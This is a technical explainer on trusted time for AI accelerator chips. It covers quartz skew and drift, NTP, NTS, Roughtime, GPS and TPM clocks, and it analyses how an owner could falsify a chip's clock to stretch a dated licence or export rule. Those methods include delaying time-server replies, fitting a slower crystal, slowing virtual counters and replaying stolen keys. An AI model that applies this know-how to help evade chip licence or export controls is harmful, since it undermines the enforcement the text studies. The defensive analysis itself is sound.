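# Trusted time, clock drift and clock skew as signs of hardware tampering

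## How a chip keeps time and how its clock can be wrong

A computer clock consists of an oscillator and a counter. The oscillator, in most machines a small piece of quartz, vibrates at a roughly known frequency. The counter counts the vibrations, and software converts the count into a date and time. No oscillator runs at exactly its nominal frequency, so every clock slowly gains or loses time, often by a few seconds a day. Most computers correct the error by checking against a server on the network.

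Trusted time is time that others can rely on even when somebody has a reason to falsify it. *SoK* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025), a survey of attacks on digital clocks, lists electricity grids, high-frequency trading and the certificates that secure websites among the systems that need it. A newer application is in AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models. Under a licence or an export rule, a buyer might be allowed to run such a chip only until a certain date or only in certain countries, and whoever enforces the rule would need a way to check whether the chip's clock is right. A change in the clock's error can also point to a change in the device, because the error's size and steadiness depend on the individual piece of quartz, on heat and voltage, and on the software between the hardware and whoever reads the clock.

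### From the oscillator to the timestamp

*Graham* (Najafi and Wei, 2022) describes how an ordinary Intel server running Linux keeps time. A 48 MHz quartz crystal feeds a phase-locked loop, a circuit that generates a fast signal in step with a slower one. The loop outputs a base clock of about 100 MHz, which drives the timestamp counter (TSC), the hardware register that programs usually end up reading when they ask Linux for the time.

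The counter holds nothing but a number of cycles since the machine powered up. The operating system makes a time of day out of it. At regular intervals a timer interrupts the processor (the "system tick") and the system updates its clock; between ticks it fills in the gap from the counter:

time now = time at last tick + (cycles now − cycles at last tick) ÷ frequency

If the software assumes a frequency of 100 MHz but the hardware runs at 100.005 MHz, the clock counts 5,000 extra cycles and gains 50 microseconds every true second. Synchronisation software occasionally corrects the accumulated error using a network time server. Finally, a program copies the clock reading into a message as the timestamp that an outsider sees.

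Most machines contain several clocks of this sort. The battery-backed real-time clock usually has its own 32,768 Hz crystal, and a network card may keep time from a 25 MHz crystal, so the clocks in one machine disagree with each other as well as with outside clocks. Reading a clock adds errors too. Najafi and Wei once saw the rate of a server's clock appear to change by 10 parts per million within a second. The change vanished when they stopped the processor from going idle, and they concluded that it came from variation in how long the processor took to wake up and record the reference pulse, not from the crystal.

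The device's owner can interfere with almost every step on this path. Anyone with administrator rights can set the system clock through the same interface that synchronisation software uses. The counter is harder to change because modern processors stop software from writing to it. But as Nasrullah and Anwar point out, the hardware features that support virtual machines added a writable offset register, which shifts the value that software sees, and Intel processors designed before 2011 let software write the counter itself. A hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, also gives each of them an emulated counter and emulated timer interrupts. The owner can also adjust the phase-locked loop's settings, as overclockers do, though a large change tends to crash the machine. The owner can heat or replace the crystal, which sits on the circuit board. Network messages arrive over the owner's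 cable, and unless special hardware writes the timestamps, the owner's software does.

### Offset, skew and drift

Kohno, Broido and Claffy (2005), in *Remote Physical Device Fingerprinting*, a paper on recognising computers from a distance by their clock errors, give the standard definitions. If R(t) is what a clock reads at true time t, then

offset(t) = R(t) − t

skew(t) = the first derivative of the offset

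Offset is measured in seconds. Skew is the rate at which the offset grows, measured in microseconds per second or, equivalently, parts per million (ppm). It is positive for a clock that runs fast. *BMAR* (2025), a paper on aligning recordings from wearable devices, defines drift as the second derivative of the offset, which is the rate at which the skew changes.

Put together, these give a formula for the whole error. The version in *On Time Synchronization Issues in Time-Sensitive Networks with Regulators and Nonideal Clocks* (2020) is, in simplified notation,

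offset(t) = x₀ + y₀t + ½Dt² + noise

where x₀ is the offset at the start, y₀ the skew at a constant temperature and D the drift that comes from the oscillator's ageing. Usage varies a good deal between fields. Many engineers call y₀ the drift, Najafi and Wei among them, so the "200 ppm drift" in their paper is a skew of 200 ppm.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so a skew of 1 ppm costs 0.0864 seconds a day. At 50 ppm:

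0.00005 × 86,400 s = 4.32 s a day

which comes to a little over two minutes in a month and about 26 minutes in a year. Drift starts small and then builds, because its term grows with the square of time. A crystal whose skew rises steadily by 5 ppm a year adds about 79 seconds of offset in the first year and about 315 seconds by the end of the second.

Dividing the permitted error by the skew gives what engineers call holdover, the time a clock can run without correction before its error passes some limit. Najafi and Wei are concerned with databases whose clocks must agree to within microseconds. Google's Spanner database allows for a skew of 200 ppm, at which a clock drifts by one microsecond every five milliseconds. A licence that expires on a date can tolerate much larger errors. With a tolerance of one minute and a skew of 50 ppm, a chip could go almost 14 days without a correction from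 a time server.

### Why identical parts differ

Quartz is piezoelectric, meaning that a voltage bends it and bending it produces a voltage. A circuit can therefore keep a quartz plate vibrating at its natural mechanical frequency. That frequency depends on the plate's dimensions, which manufacturers can control only to a limited precision. Vig (1992), in *Introduction to Quartz Frequency Standards*, an older US Army reference, notes that a typical 5 MHz plate is about a million atomic layers thick, so contamination equal in mass to one layer of quartz shifts the frequency by about 1 ppm. A difference of a few minutes of arc in the angle of the cut also noticeably changes how the crystal responds to temperature.

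Najafi and Wei put the usual cutting tolerance of computer crystals at about ±50 ppm, with ±20 ppm for a common type of clock chip in Intel systems. The capacitance of the surrounding circuit also shifts the frequency. *RTC Timekeeping Accuracy* (2026), a guide to real-time clocks from the chipmaker NXP, gives the example of a crystal made for a load of 12.5 picofarads, which runs about 60 ppm fast when the board provides only 7. Manufacturers also use different but equivalent crystals in the same model of motherboard. The spread among servers is usually smaller than the worst case on the data sheets. *Exploiting a Natural Network Effect for Scalable, Fine-grained Clock Synchronization* (2018) reports typical differences of 5 to 10 microseconds per second between servers on two test systems, and at most 30.

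Most of this error is fixed for the life of the part, and synchronisation software learns it and subtracts it. What remains comes mainly from temperature. For the tuning-fork crystals in real-time clocks the response is a parabola:

change in skew = −0.035 ppm/°C² × (T − 25 °C)²

A crystal whose cut leaves it 20 ppm fast at 25 °C gains 1.73 seconds a day at that temperature. If the case warms to 45 °C, the parabolic temperature effect lowers the skew by 0.035 × 20² = 14 ppm, to +6 ppm, and the clock gains only about half a second a day. At 85 °C the effect lowers the skew by 126 ppm, to −106 ppm, and the clock loses more than nine seconds a day without any tampering.

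The standard formula alone cannot accurately predict that change from a thermometer reading. According to Microchip's *32.768 kHz Crystal Oscillator Temperature Drift*, the coefficient typically varies by ±15% between crystals, and the 25 °C turning point by ±5 °C. With those tolerances, the change at 85 °C can be anywhere from about −90 to −170 ppm. NXP therefore measures its most accurate clock modules at three or more temperatures during manufacture and stores each crystal's curve in the module.

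The megahertz crystals behind a processor's counter have a different cut, and their frequency follows a flatter, cubic curve as temperature changes. Najafi and Wei estimate that a server's skew would change by only about 20 ppm if it overheated from 60 to 80 °C. They also measured the curve on Raspberry Pi boards, using a hair dryer and a bucket of ice. Each board gave nearly the same curve every time, but boards of the same model gave clearly different ones. Once it had learned a board's curve, their software kept the clock within about 0.1 ppm for most of an eight-hour test without outside correction. The error rose to 0.33 ppm above 85 °C, where the software had little data to learn from. A crystal's response to heat is useful as evidence because it is repeatable and differs between boards, but a board's owner can learn the curve as well as a verifier can.

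Supply voltage has little effect on a quartz oscillator's frequency, usually about 1 ppm per volt, and a healthy power supply varies by only a few hundredths of a volt. The frequency also shifts slowly with age, as mounting stresses relax and stray molecules settle on the plate or leave it. Najafi and Wei found a shift of about 1 ppm after seven months. Vig describes ageing as roughly logarithmic, fastest when the oscillator is new, with a new cycle starting whenever the crystal's temperature changes. A change in frequency after a restart may help show whether a device has been off. In one of Vig's examples, an oscillator with a built-in oven ran about 7 parts per billion lower after 14 days without power, and took about a month to return to its earlier ageing rate.

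Better oscillators limit the effect of temperature. A temperature-compensated oscillator (TCXO) uses a sensor to apply a correcting voltage to the circuit. An oven-controlled one (OCXO) keeps the crystal at a constant temperature, which makes it larger and more expensive and uses more power. *Crystal Oscillators in OSNMA-Enabled Receivers* (2025), on satellite navigation in cars, gives compensated types a stability of a few ppm, with expensive ones reaching 0.1 ppm. Either kind is affordable for an expensive chip. In 2022 Najafi and Wei found a suitable compensated part for about $2 and an oven-controlled one for about $70.

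Oscillators built entirely in silicon are much worse timekeepers. An RC oscillator keeps time by charging and discharging a capacitor through a resistor, and the one in Microchip's *Main RC Oscillator* data sheet is accurate to ±2% between 0 and 50 °C, and to ±5% over its full range. A ring oscillator is a loop of logic gates that a signal travels around repeatedly, so its frequency depends on how fast the transistors switch. *Dose rate dependence of TID damage to 65 nm CMOS transistors* (2024) reports measurements of ring oscillators on a detector chip for the ATLAS experiment at CERN. Their frequencies rose by up to 300 MHz as the supply rose from 1.0 to 1.3 volts, and changed by up to 20 MHz between −12 °C and room temperature. *Ring oscillator performance of the ATLAS inner tracker pixel readout chip* (2026) confirms, in simulation and measurement, that such rings slow down as they warm.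 Ring oscillators are poor clocks because of this sensitivity, but it also makes them fairly good at detecting a disturbed supply.

| Oscillator | Error across its temperature range | Time error per day at that rate | Ageing per year (1992 figures, Vig) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quartz | ±25 ppm (Vig) | 2.2 s | 5–10 ppm |
| Temperature-compensated quartz | ±1 ppm (Najafi and Wei) | 0.09 s | 0.5–2 ppm |
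| Oven-controlled quartz | ±0.001 ppm (Najafi and Wei) | 0.09 ms | 0.05–0.1 ppm |
| On-die RC, 0–50 °C | ±20,000 ppm (Microchip) | 29 min | – |

The quartz rows leave out the fixed error from cutting the crystal. Even with that error included, they are hard to reconcile with Nasrullah and Anwar's remark that a cheap quartz clock, disconnected from its server, may drift by several minutes a day. Three minutes a day is about 2,000 ppm, some forty times the usual cutting tolerance. A quartz clock that inaccurate is broken, or someone has tampered with it.

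### Three ways to falsify a clock

Nasrullah and Anwar list four properties of a good clock: it never runs backwards, it keeps a constant rate, its rate matches that of a reference clock, and it counts from the same starting date as the reference. They classify attacks by which of these properties they break. The differences are easiest to see on a plot of the clock's offset against true time. An untampered, uncorrected clock appears as an almost straight line whose slope is the skew, with gentle bends as the room warms and cools.

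A jump in time, which the survey calls time travel, breaks the line. If a clock is set back by an hour, the offset drops at once by 3,600 seconds, then continues at its old slope. In one of the survey's cases, a person accepts a contract and, before signing it, sets the device's clock back to a date before the unfavourable clauses were added. The offset register in processors that support virtual machines produces the same step without any change to the system clock's own settings.

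When somebody changes a clock's rate ("time warping"), the plot of its offset over time bends but doesn't jump, and the offset then moves steadily away from its expected value. A clock made to run 1% slow loses 36 seconds an hour. A hypervisor can slow a virtual machine's clock by slowing its emulated counter and delaying its timer interrupts. On hardware whose counter follows the processor's speed, an administrator can change the clock's rate by changing that speed while the operating system keeps dividing the count by the old frequency.

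An owner who slows a chip's clock to extend a dated licence gains little time unless the change is large enough for a verifier to detect. Gaining 30 days in a year requires slowing the clock by about 8%, or 82,000 ppm, which no working quartz crystal would do by itself. Staying within a 50 ppm tolerance gains only 26 minutes. But if the chip keeps time from an on-die RC oscillator, an untampered chip may already be off by 2%, and an owner who stays within that error can gain a week a year.

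Added uncertainty doesn't change the long-run slope, but it scatters the readings around the line, widening it into a band. For example, a clock that was accurate to a millisecond might now be accurate only to a second. Nasrullah and Anwar describe a malicious device driver that delays system ticks by flooding the processor with interrupts, and an attacker who lowers the processor's voltage just as it computes a new timestamp. An owner gains no time directly from this, but the added uncertainty can hide a change in skew. A 1 ppm change takes more than eleven days to move the line by one second, and until then it can go unnoticed within a band one second wide.

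In practice, a verifier has only scattered points to plot, one for each report. If somebody sets a clock back by a tenth of a second every hour, daily reports will make it look like a clock with an extra 28 ppm of negative skew. Innocent causes also produce the same shapes as tampering. A correction from a time server makes a step, and a failed fan makes a bend. The plot can show what happened to a clock's reading, but a verifier needs other evidence to determine who did it or why.

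### What a signed report establishes

The owner's software can put any number in a timestamp, so a verifier wants the timestamp to come from a source outside that software's control. One candidate is an enclave, a region of a program that the processor shields from the operating system. Enclaves are one type of trusted execution environment, and these environments differ in how much hardware they control. Code in an Intel SGX enclave has protected memory but depends on the untrusted operating system for timers and network access. ARM's TrustZone gives its protected software its own secure counter and timer, but these help only as long as that software is sound. Nasrullah and Anwar count 50 vulnerabilities, seven of them critical, found between 2018 and 2023 in OP-TEE, a widely used system of this kind.

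The enclave, or the chip's own firmware, can then issue an attestation report, a statement about the device's state signed with a key held in the hardware. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records to confirm that a genuine chip produced the statement. The signature stays valid, however, so an owner could save an old report and send it again. To prevent this, the verifier puts a nonce, a fresh random number, in each request, and the device has to include it in the signed report. Nobody could have known the number beforehand, so the device must have signed the report after the verifier sent the request.

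None of this reasoning involves the device's clock. Suppose a verifier sends a nonce at 12:00:00 and at 12:00:01 receives a correctly signed report containing that nonce and a clock reading of 11:00:00. The report passes every check, even though the device's clock is an hour slow. The verifier's own clock establishes that the report is at most a second old, and the device's reading is just another field covered by the signature.

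The exchange does let the verifier measure the error. If the request left at t₁, the answer arrived at t₂ and the device read its clock in between, then

R − t₂ ≤ offset ≤ R − t₁

where R is the reading in the report. The uncertainty equals the round-trip time, a second in this example and often much less. But the result describes a clock only if R came from one. If the owner can choose the value before the hardware signs it, the verifier has measured, quite precisely, the offset of a number that the owner made up.

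### When the owner is the adversary

Most work on clock security assumes that the person who holds the device wants the right time and that an attacker is trying to make it wrong. Nasrullah and Anwar consider attackers who may have physical access to the machine, privileged access to its software, or control of a network device between it and the time server, but in each of their cases a wrong clock could harm a victim. The owner of a licensed chip has all three kinds of access at once and may benefit from a wrong clock.

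That rules out many of the usual remedies, such as patching the operating system, switching off virtualisation features and consulting several time servers, because an administrator has to carry them out and here the administrator works for the adversary. The owner also has time, and can buy a second chip to practise on, delay a report until it suits them, or keep the machine off the network for a month and claim that a cable was faulty.

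The owner cannot easily get at the signing key, any counter that the chip closes to all software, the verifier's nonce or the verifier's own clock. But the owner can still make the closed counter run slow by fitting a slower crystal, because on most boards the pulses it counts come from a crystal outside the chip. The hardware then signs the wrong reading with a genuine key.

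## Getting authenticated time over a network

If an owner fits a slower crystal, the chip has no internal reference to check its count against. It must request the time from a remote server, and both the request and the reply travel over the owner's cable. Cryptography can show which server sent the reply and that nobody changed it on the way. Establishing how long the reply took to arrive is harder, because the chip can time it only with its own clock.

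### The four timestamps of NTP

Most computers on the internet set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). Mills (2010), in *NTPv4 Specification*, defined the version in general use for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF publishes the internet's technical standards as numbered documents called RFCs, and this one is RFC 5905. A client, the machine that needs the time, sends a request to a server, and the two machines record four clock readings:

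- T1, the client's clock as the request leaves
- T2, the server's clock as the request arrives
- T3, the server's clock as the reply leaves
- T4, the client's clock as the reply arrives

From these the client calculates

θ = ½ [(T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)]

δ = (T4 − T1) − (T3 − T2)

δ is the round-trip delay, and θ is how far the server's clock is ahead of the client's. If the server's clock is correct, θ is the client's offset with the sign reversed, so a client clock that is one second behind has an offset of −1 second and a θ of +1 second.

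Suppose the request spends p seconds on the way and the reply q seconds. Then T2 − T1 equals the true difference between the clocks plus p, and T3 − T4 equals the true difference minus q. Putting these into the formula gives

θ = true difference + ½ (p − q)

The travel times cancel if they are equal. The client can measure their sum but not each one separately, so NTP treats them as equal. The signs are easy to get wrong. In 2017 Ferenc Wágner proposed changing the last term of the formula to T4 − T3, because the sample program in the standard had it that way. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2017) records the rejection of his change five years later. With his sign, the true difference between the clocks would cancel instead of the travel times, and the result would always be half the round-trip delay.

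Take a client whose clock is exactly right, with a server 20 milliseconds away in each direction that needs 1 millisecond to answer. The readings, in milliseconds, are 0, 20, 21 and 41, so θ = ½ (20 − 20) = 0. Now somebody on the path holds the reply for two seconds. T4 becomes 2,041 and

θ = ½ (20 − 2,020) = −1,000 ms

The client's software then sets a correct clock back by one second, half of the added delay. If the attacker had delayed the request by two seconds instead, θ would have been +1,000 ms and the clock would have jumped forward. An owner who wants a licence with an expiry date to last longer would therefore delay the replies and let the requests through.

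### Delay attacks and their limit

A time reading is wrong by however long it spent in transit, whereas most data is just as good if it arrives late. This is why Nasrullah and Anwar call timing systems uniquely sensitive to delay. RFC 7384, the IETF's list of threats to time protocols, accordingly has a separate entry for delaying packets, apart from those for replaying or intercepting them. Encryption and signatures don't prevent delay attacks, because a delayed message is still authentic and unaltered.

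A delay attack does lengthen the round trip. Neither p nor q can be negative, so the error in θ can never exceed half of δ. *Request for code & logic review*, a post on the NTPsec software project's mailing list, explains how a client calculates the largest possible error in its result. The client takes half the round trip and adds small allowances for the precision of both clocks and for its own clock gaining or losing up to 15 ppm while the packets are in flight. On a 40-millisecond round trip, the 15 ppm comes to 0.6 microseconds. The 15 ppm rate does not allow for an owner who tampers with the clock hardware. It is well below the ±50 ppm cutting tolerance of a computer crystal, presumably because a synchronised client has already learned most of its fixed skew.

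A client can limit the damage by rejecting slow replies. If it rejects every round trip longer than one second, delay alone can't push its clock more than half a second from the server's. Repeating the attack doesn't add to the error, because each exchange measures the difference between the clocks anew.

An attacker can imitate clock skew by steadily increasing the network delay, but only briefly if the client limits the round-trip time. Suppose a client asks for the time every 64 seconds and an attacker makes each reply 6.4 milliseconds later than the one before. The measured θ falls by 3.2 milliseconds each time, as if the client's crystal were running 50 ppm fast. With a one-second limit on the round trip, the attacker can keep this up for only about 2.8 hours. Over 30 days, the same limit keeps the false skew below 0.4 ppm, even if the attacker starts by delaying the requests and ends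 by delaying the replies.

### Network Time Security

In plain NTP, the client sends a 48-byte request and receives a 48-byte reply, which anyone who controls the network path can forge. Obleukhov (2026), in *NTS*, describes how Meta fixed this in its public time service with Network Time Security (NTS), which the IETF specified in RFC 8915.

NTS starts with an encrypted connection like the ones secure websites use. The client checks the server's certificate, and the two machines derive two shared keys, one for each direction. The server also sends eight "cookies", encrypted packages from which it can later recover those keys, and closes the connection. After that, the client sends normal NTP requests with three additions: a unique identifier, one of the cookies, and an authenticator, which is a code calculated from the message and a shared key. The server decrypts the cookie, recovers the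 keys and checks the code. Its reply contains the same identifier, its own authenticator and new cookies. Because the keys travel inside the cookies, Meta's servers store nothing about individual clients.

An attacker without the keys cannot forge a reply that passes the client's check. An old reply fails too, because its identifier doesn't match any pending request. Meta's servers send no error message when a check fails, so an attacker cannot use forged packets to push clients into setting up new keys.

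NTS authenticates the server and the contents of its message, but it cannot test whether the server's clock is right. A client that receives a false time cannot prove to anyone else that the server sent it, because the client holds the same keys as the server and could have written the reply itself. A delayed reply passes every cryptographic check, and the specification treats delay attacks as a separate problem. The specification also warns of "NTS stripping", in which an attacker blocks the protected exchange in the hope that the client will fall back on plain NTP. A licensed chip would need firmware that never falls back, because the chip's owner can block the protected exchange.

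NTS also has a circular dependence on time. A certificate is valid only between two dates, so a client has to know the time before it can check the time server's certificate. Obleukhov describes two common workarounds and considers both bad. A device can skip the date check until its clock is set, which leaves it unprotected when it most needs protection, or both sides can tolerate a difference of a few minutes between their clocks.

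The maximum lifetime of web certificates is also shrinking. It fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. By then, a device whose clock is two months slow will reject a valid new certificate. The same device would accept one that had expired a month earlier, so an owner who has obtained an old server key could use it to impersonate the server.

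### Roughtime step by step

Roughtime is a protocol for devices that start up with no usable clock. Its specification, *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026, draft 19), avoids the circular certificate check by having each device store a list of time servers and their long-term public keys. Those keys have no expiry date to check, so a device can still use them after years in a warehouse.

The device first generates a nonce of 32 random bytes and sends it to a server, along with a field indicating which long-term key it expects the server to use. It normally pads the request to at least 1,024 bytes. Servers must never send a reply longer than the request, which stops attackers from using them to flood somebody else with traffic.

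Signing is fairly expensive, so the server collects requests and signs them in batches. It uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value, here 32 bytes, in such a way that nobody can practically find other data with the same value. The server hashes every request in the batch, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, is left. The structure is called a Merkle tree. With four requests whose hashes are L0, L1, L2 and L3,

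root = H( H(L0, L1), H(L2, L3) )

where H is the hash function. The device that sent the third request already has L2. The server sends it L3 and H(L0, L1), and with those two values the device can calculate the root for itself. If the answer equals the signed root, the device's nonce must have been in the batch before the server signed. A batch of 1,024 requests takes one signature, and each device needs only ten extra hashes, or 320 bytes, to check it.

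The server then signs a short message that contains the root, a midpoint and a radius. The midpoint is its timestamp for the moment of processing, in whole seconds, and the radius is its estimate of how far the midpoint could be from the true time. The radius must be at least one second, and servers without information about leap seconds should use at least three. This is far less precise than the 100 microseconds that Meta reports for its NTP service, but it is precise enough for a licence that expires on a date.

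For everyday signing the server uses a temporary key, so that its operator can keep the long-term key on a machine away from the internet. The reply includes a certificate in which the long-term key vouches for the temporary one between two stated times. The device has to check four things:

1. The long-term key signed the certificate.
2. The midpoint lies between the certificate's two times.
3. The device's own request leads to the root.
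4. The temporary key signed the message with the root, midpoint and radius.

A reply that passes verification is authentic and was created after the nonce. Ladd and Dansarie note that its timestamp can still be wrong.

Two weaknesses matter most when the owner is the adversary. The first is that someone who steals a temporary key can keep signing times within its validity period after that period has ended. A chip without a clock checks the midpoint only against the dates in the certificate, so an owner with a stolen key from one week in March could keep the chip's time within that week for years. Querying several servers defends against this, because the owner would need a stolen key for each one, with overlapping periods. The second weakness is the nonce. If the owner can make the chip's random number generator repeat itself, they can predict a nonce, send the request today, store the signed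 reply, and deliver it next year.

### Proving that a server gave a false time

A single Roughtime server can still sign whatever time its operator chooses, so the protocol links replies from different servers into a chain that establishes their order.

The device picks at least three servers at random from its list and asks them one after another. It makes up the first nonce at random. Every later nonce is

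nonce = H(previous reply, fresh random value)

Nobody can calculate this nonce before the previous reply exists. If server B signs a message that depends on it, B must have signed after server A did. The times they report should agree with that order, within their radii. So for any reply i that came before a reply j, the device checks that

midpoint(i) − radius(i) ≤ midpoint(j) + radius(j)

If both radii are one second and A reports 12:00:00 before B reports 11:00:02, then A's reply allows no time before 11:59:59 and B's allows none after 11:00:03. B provably signed after A, yet its time is about an hour earlier, so at least one of them was wrong. The two replies alone don't show which, but a third server that agreed with A would strongly suggest it was B.

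The check only catches a reply whose time is earlier than the previous server's. If B had been an hour fast, its reply would have looked like an acceptable later time than A's. The device therefore queries all the servers twice in the same order. On the second round A answers after B, but A's correct time is about an hour earlier than B's, so the device detects the inconsistency. Without the second round, the device would miss a fast clock on the last server or a slow clock on the first.

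The device can put the evidence in what the draft calls a malfeasance report. For each server, the report contains the request, the reply, the server's public key and the random value used in the nonce. Anyone can recalculate the nonces, verify the signatures and repeat the comparison without trusting the device or its clock. A malicious client cannot incriminate honest servers this way, because correct times always pass the comparison. However, the chain cannot expose servers that all give the same false time, and it misses disagreements smaller than the sum of the two radii. The draft therefore requires a device to have at least three working servers, each run by a different party.

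Ladd and Dansarie leave judging such reports and removing bad servers from the list to institutions that do not exist yet. They mention an online forum with human judges as a simple option. A device that finds an inconsistency should alert its user and, if it can, send the report to a web address. Neither step helps if the user is the adversary and controls the network connection.

For licensed chips, the proof may be more useful to the owner. A regulator or chipmaker could run the time server itself, and the owner might reasonably worry that it would move the date forward to end a licence early. If the chip also queried independent servers in the same chain, the owner would have signed evidence of the discrepancy to take to court.

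The protocol is close to publication but still experimental. The IESG, the IETF's steering group, approved draft 19 as an Experimental RFC, and a log kept by IANA (2026), the body that assigns protocol numbers, lists the approval notice on 27 March 2026. Minutes from the IETF (2026) working group on network time show the document still with the RFC Editor on 21 July, and no published RFC appears to have followed by early December. Shortly before the July meeting, developers tested their programs against each other. Few programs supported one of the two permitted transport methods, and mismatched draft versions interfered with the tests.

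### Khronos and the limits of voting

Most NTP clients use servers that they have no reason to trust. Nasrullah and Anwar cite research in which a few malicious servers in the public NTP pool could disrupt timekeeping across a continent. The IETF's *A Secure Selection and Filtering Mechanism for the Network Time Protocol* (2024) describes Khronos, a program that runs beside an ordinary NTP client as a watchdog against this kind of attack. Khronos samples servers at random from a large pool, discards the lowest and highest thirds of their answers, and averages the rest. If the average is too far from the NTP client's time, Khronos can correct the client's time.

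Khronos is the easiest of these schemes to adopt because it needs no change to servers or messages, but it doesn't authenticate anything. It relies on the difficulty of corrupting many servers or network paths at once, which an attacker beside the client doesn't need to do. Nasrullah and Anwar make this criticism of Chronos, the research design behind Khronos, which they say overlooks devices such as home routers. They also cite work suggesting that Chronos's defence against attacks on DNS, the internet's address directory, may make those attacks easier. The owner of a licensed chip is in the same position as a home router and can delay every reply. A delay of two seconds shifts every sample by one second, so discarding the extremes doesn't help.

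Running Khronos over NTS would stop the owner from forging the replies, though not from delaying them. It would also need a large pool of servers that support NTS. An experimental NTS pool had about 20 members in July 2026, according to the IETF minutes.

### Satellite time

GPS satellites carry atomic clocks and broadcast the time continuously. A receiver compares the arrival times of signals from several satellites to work out its position and its clock's offset. The receiver sends no request, so it cannot send a nonce or measure a round-trip time.

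An attacker can record genuine signals and replay them later. Nasrullah and Anwar note that one antenna is enough if the replayed signal reaches the receiver with more power than the real one. Physical access makes the attack easier, because the attacker can unscrew the antenna and plug in a cheap device that generates false signals. The owner of a chip can do this at leisure in their own building and choose any date.

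Ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no authentication. Galileo, the European system, attaches authentication codes to its navigation data, which prevents an attacker from inventing messages. An attacker can still replay a recording of a real broadcast, because its codes remain valid, and a receiver can recognise the recording as old only if it already has a roughly correct clock from another source. Satellite time is therefore a sensible way for an honest operator to check network time, but it is a poor source for a chip that must be secure against whoever installed the antenna.

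| Method | What it authenticates | Effect of a server with a false time | Effect of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain NTP | Nothing | The client may adopt it | Error up to half the round trip |
| NTS | The server and its message | The client may adopt it and has no proof for others | Error up to half the round trip |
| Khronos with plain NTP | Nothing | Harmless while such servers are a small minority | An equal delay on every reply passes |
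| Roughtime | The server's key, its timestamp and the client's nonce | Chained replies can prove an inconsistency | Uncertainty grows by the round trip |
| Civilian GPS | Nothing | Not applicable | No round trip limits the error |

### What a reply establishes when it arrives

A Roughtime reply puts limits on the true time that hold however the delay divides between the two directions. Let M be the midpoint, r the radius and T the true time when the reply reaches the device. If the server is honest, it processed the request at some moment between M − r and M + r. The reply cannot arrive before that moment, so T is later than M − r. The request had already left by then, so no more than one full round trip can separate the processing from the arrival. If the round trip really took ρ seconds,

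M − r < T < M + r + ρ

A delay attack makes ρ larger and the range wider, but the true time stays inside it. Nobody hands the device the value of ρ, however. The device reads its own clock when it sends the request and again when the reply comes, and subtracts. Call the result m. If the clock's skew is certain to be within ±φ, then ρ is at most m ÷ (1 − φ), and

M − r < T < M + r + m ÷ (1 − φ)

After the reply, the device has to advance the range using the same clock. Ladd and Dansarie widen the range by φ × d on each side after d seconds. With a φ of 50 ppm, this adds 4.3 seconds per side per day.

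Both steps depend on φ, and an owner who can slow the clock by more than φ can hide a delay. For example, a chip might reject any reply that takes more than five seconds by its own clock. It sends a request at 11:59:59.9, and an honest server processes it at 12:00:00 and answers with a radius of one second. The owner intercepts the reply a tenth of a second later, holds it for 40 seconds and releases it at 12:00:40.1. The true round trip is 40.2 seconds.

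An untampered clock measures those 40.2 seconds, and the chip rejects the reply. Even with no time limit, the chip would calculate a range from 11:59:59 to 12:00:41.2, which includes the right answer. If the owner has slowed the clock to a tenth of its proper speed, the chip measures 4.02 seconds, accepts the reply and calculates a range from 11:59:59 to 12:00:05.02. The true time is 35 seconds past the end of that range, even though every signature is genuine, the nonce is fresh and the server is honest. The 50 ppm allowance for skew adds only 0.2 milliseconds here, which is far too small to cover the error.

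Slowing a clock tenfold is realistic where software supplies the counter, as it can in a virtual machine. Attacks on enclaves can even suspend the program while it waits, so that no time seems to pass. A slower crystal on the board allows much less slowing, because a large change tends to crash the processor. If the clock runs 8% slow, a five-second limit lasts 5.4 true seconds. Round-trip time can also be evidence of how far away a device is, but if the device does the timing, an owner who can slow its clock can distort that measurement too.

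If the owner can slow the clock only moderately, a licence check can remove most of the benefit of delaying a reply by comparing the expiry date with the latest possible time in the range. A delayed reply then makes the licence appear to expire sooner. The same delay would help the owner if the check used the midpoint or NTP's estimate. The drawback is that an honest customer on a slow network loses a few seconds of the licence.

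The owner has more to gain between replies. A chip that runs 8% slow and requests the time once a day by its own clock actually does so every 26 hours and 5 minutes. By then it is about two hours behind. The next valid reply corrects the error, which would otherwise grow to about a month over a year. But the owner can also unplug the cable, so how far the clock can fall behind depends on how long the chip will run without a reply, an interval it has to measure on its own clock.

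## Protected clocks inside a device and physical attacks on them

Between authenticated replies, a chip has to keep time on its own. Its ordinary system clock cannot do this securely because the owner's software can rewrite it, so some security hardware has a separate clock that accepts only a few commands. A well-documented one is in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor in most modern PCs and servers that stores keys and signs statements about the machine. The *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), a specification from the industry consortium behind the TPM, the Trusted Computing Group, sets out the clock's rules. The group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page dates the later version 185 to March 2026.

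### Time and Clock in a TPM

A TPM keeps two values in milliseconds, called Time and Clock. Time is how long the timing circuit has had power. No command can set it, and it returns to zero when the circuit loses power. Clock advances at the same rate as Time, but the TPM saves it in permanent memory and resumes from the saved value at the next start. Software with the right password can move Clock forward to make up for the hours when the machine was off.

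Software can move Clock back only by clearing the TPM for a new owner, which sets Clock to zero. Clearing also makes the previous owner's signing keys unusable, so nobody can then sign an earlier time with the same key, unless the key was of a type that can be copied out of the TPM.

Permanent memory can wear out if the TPM writes to it too often, so the specification lets a TPM save Clock as rarely as every 2²² milliseconds, or about 70 minutes. After a sudden power cut, Clock resumes from the last saved value and may repeat more than an hour of readings. A "safe" flag is then off to show that readings may be repeats. It comes back on at the next save, by which time Clock has passed every value it could have reported before. An orderly shutdown saves the exact value, so no readings repeat.

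Two counters record interruptions. The reset count goes up when the TPM starts without its previous state, as after an ordinary reboot. The restart count goes up when the machine resumes from sleep and in a few other cases, such as the launch of a separately measured operating system. The restart count returns to zero whenever the reset count goes up.

A TPM can sign all of these values on request. The manual page tpm2-tools' *tpm2_gettime(1)*, for a command-line program that makes the request, shows a sample report with these fields:

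| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 13,673,142 | The timing circuit has had power for about 3 hours 48 minutes |
| Clock | 13,673,142 | Same as Time, so nobody has moved it forward |
| Reset count | 0 | No resets since somebody last cleared the TPM |
| Restart count | 0 | No restarts since then |
| Safe | yes | Clock is not repeating an earlier value |

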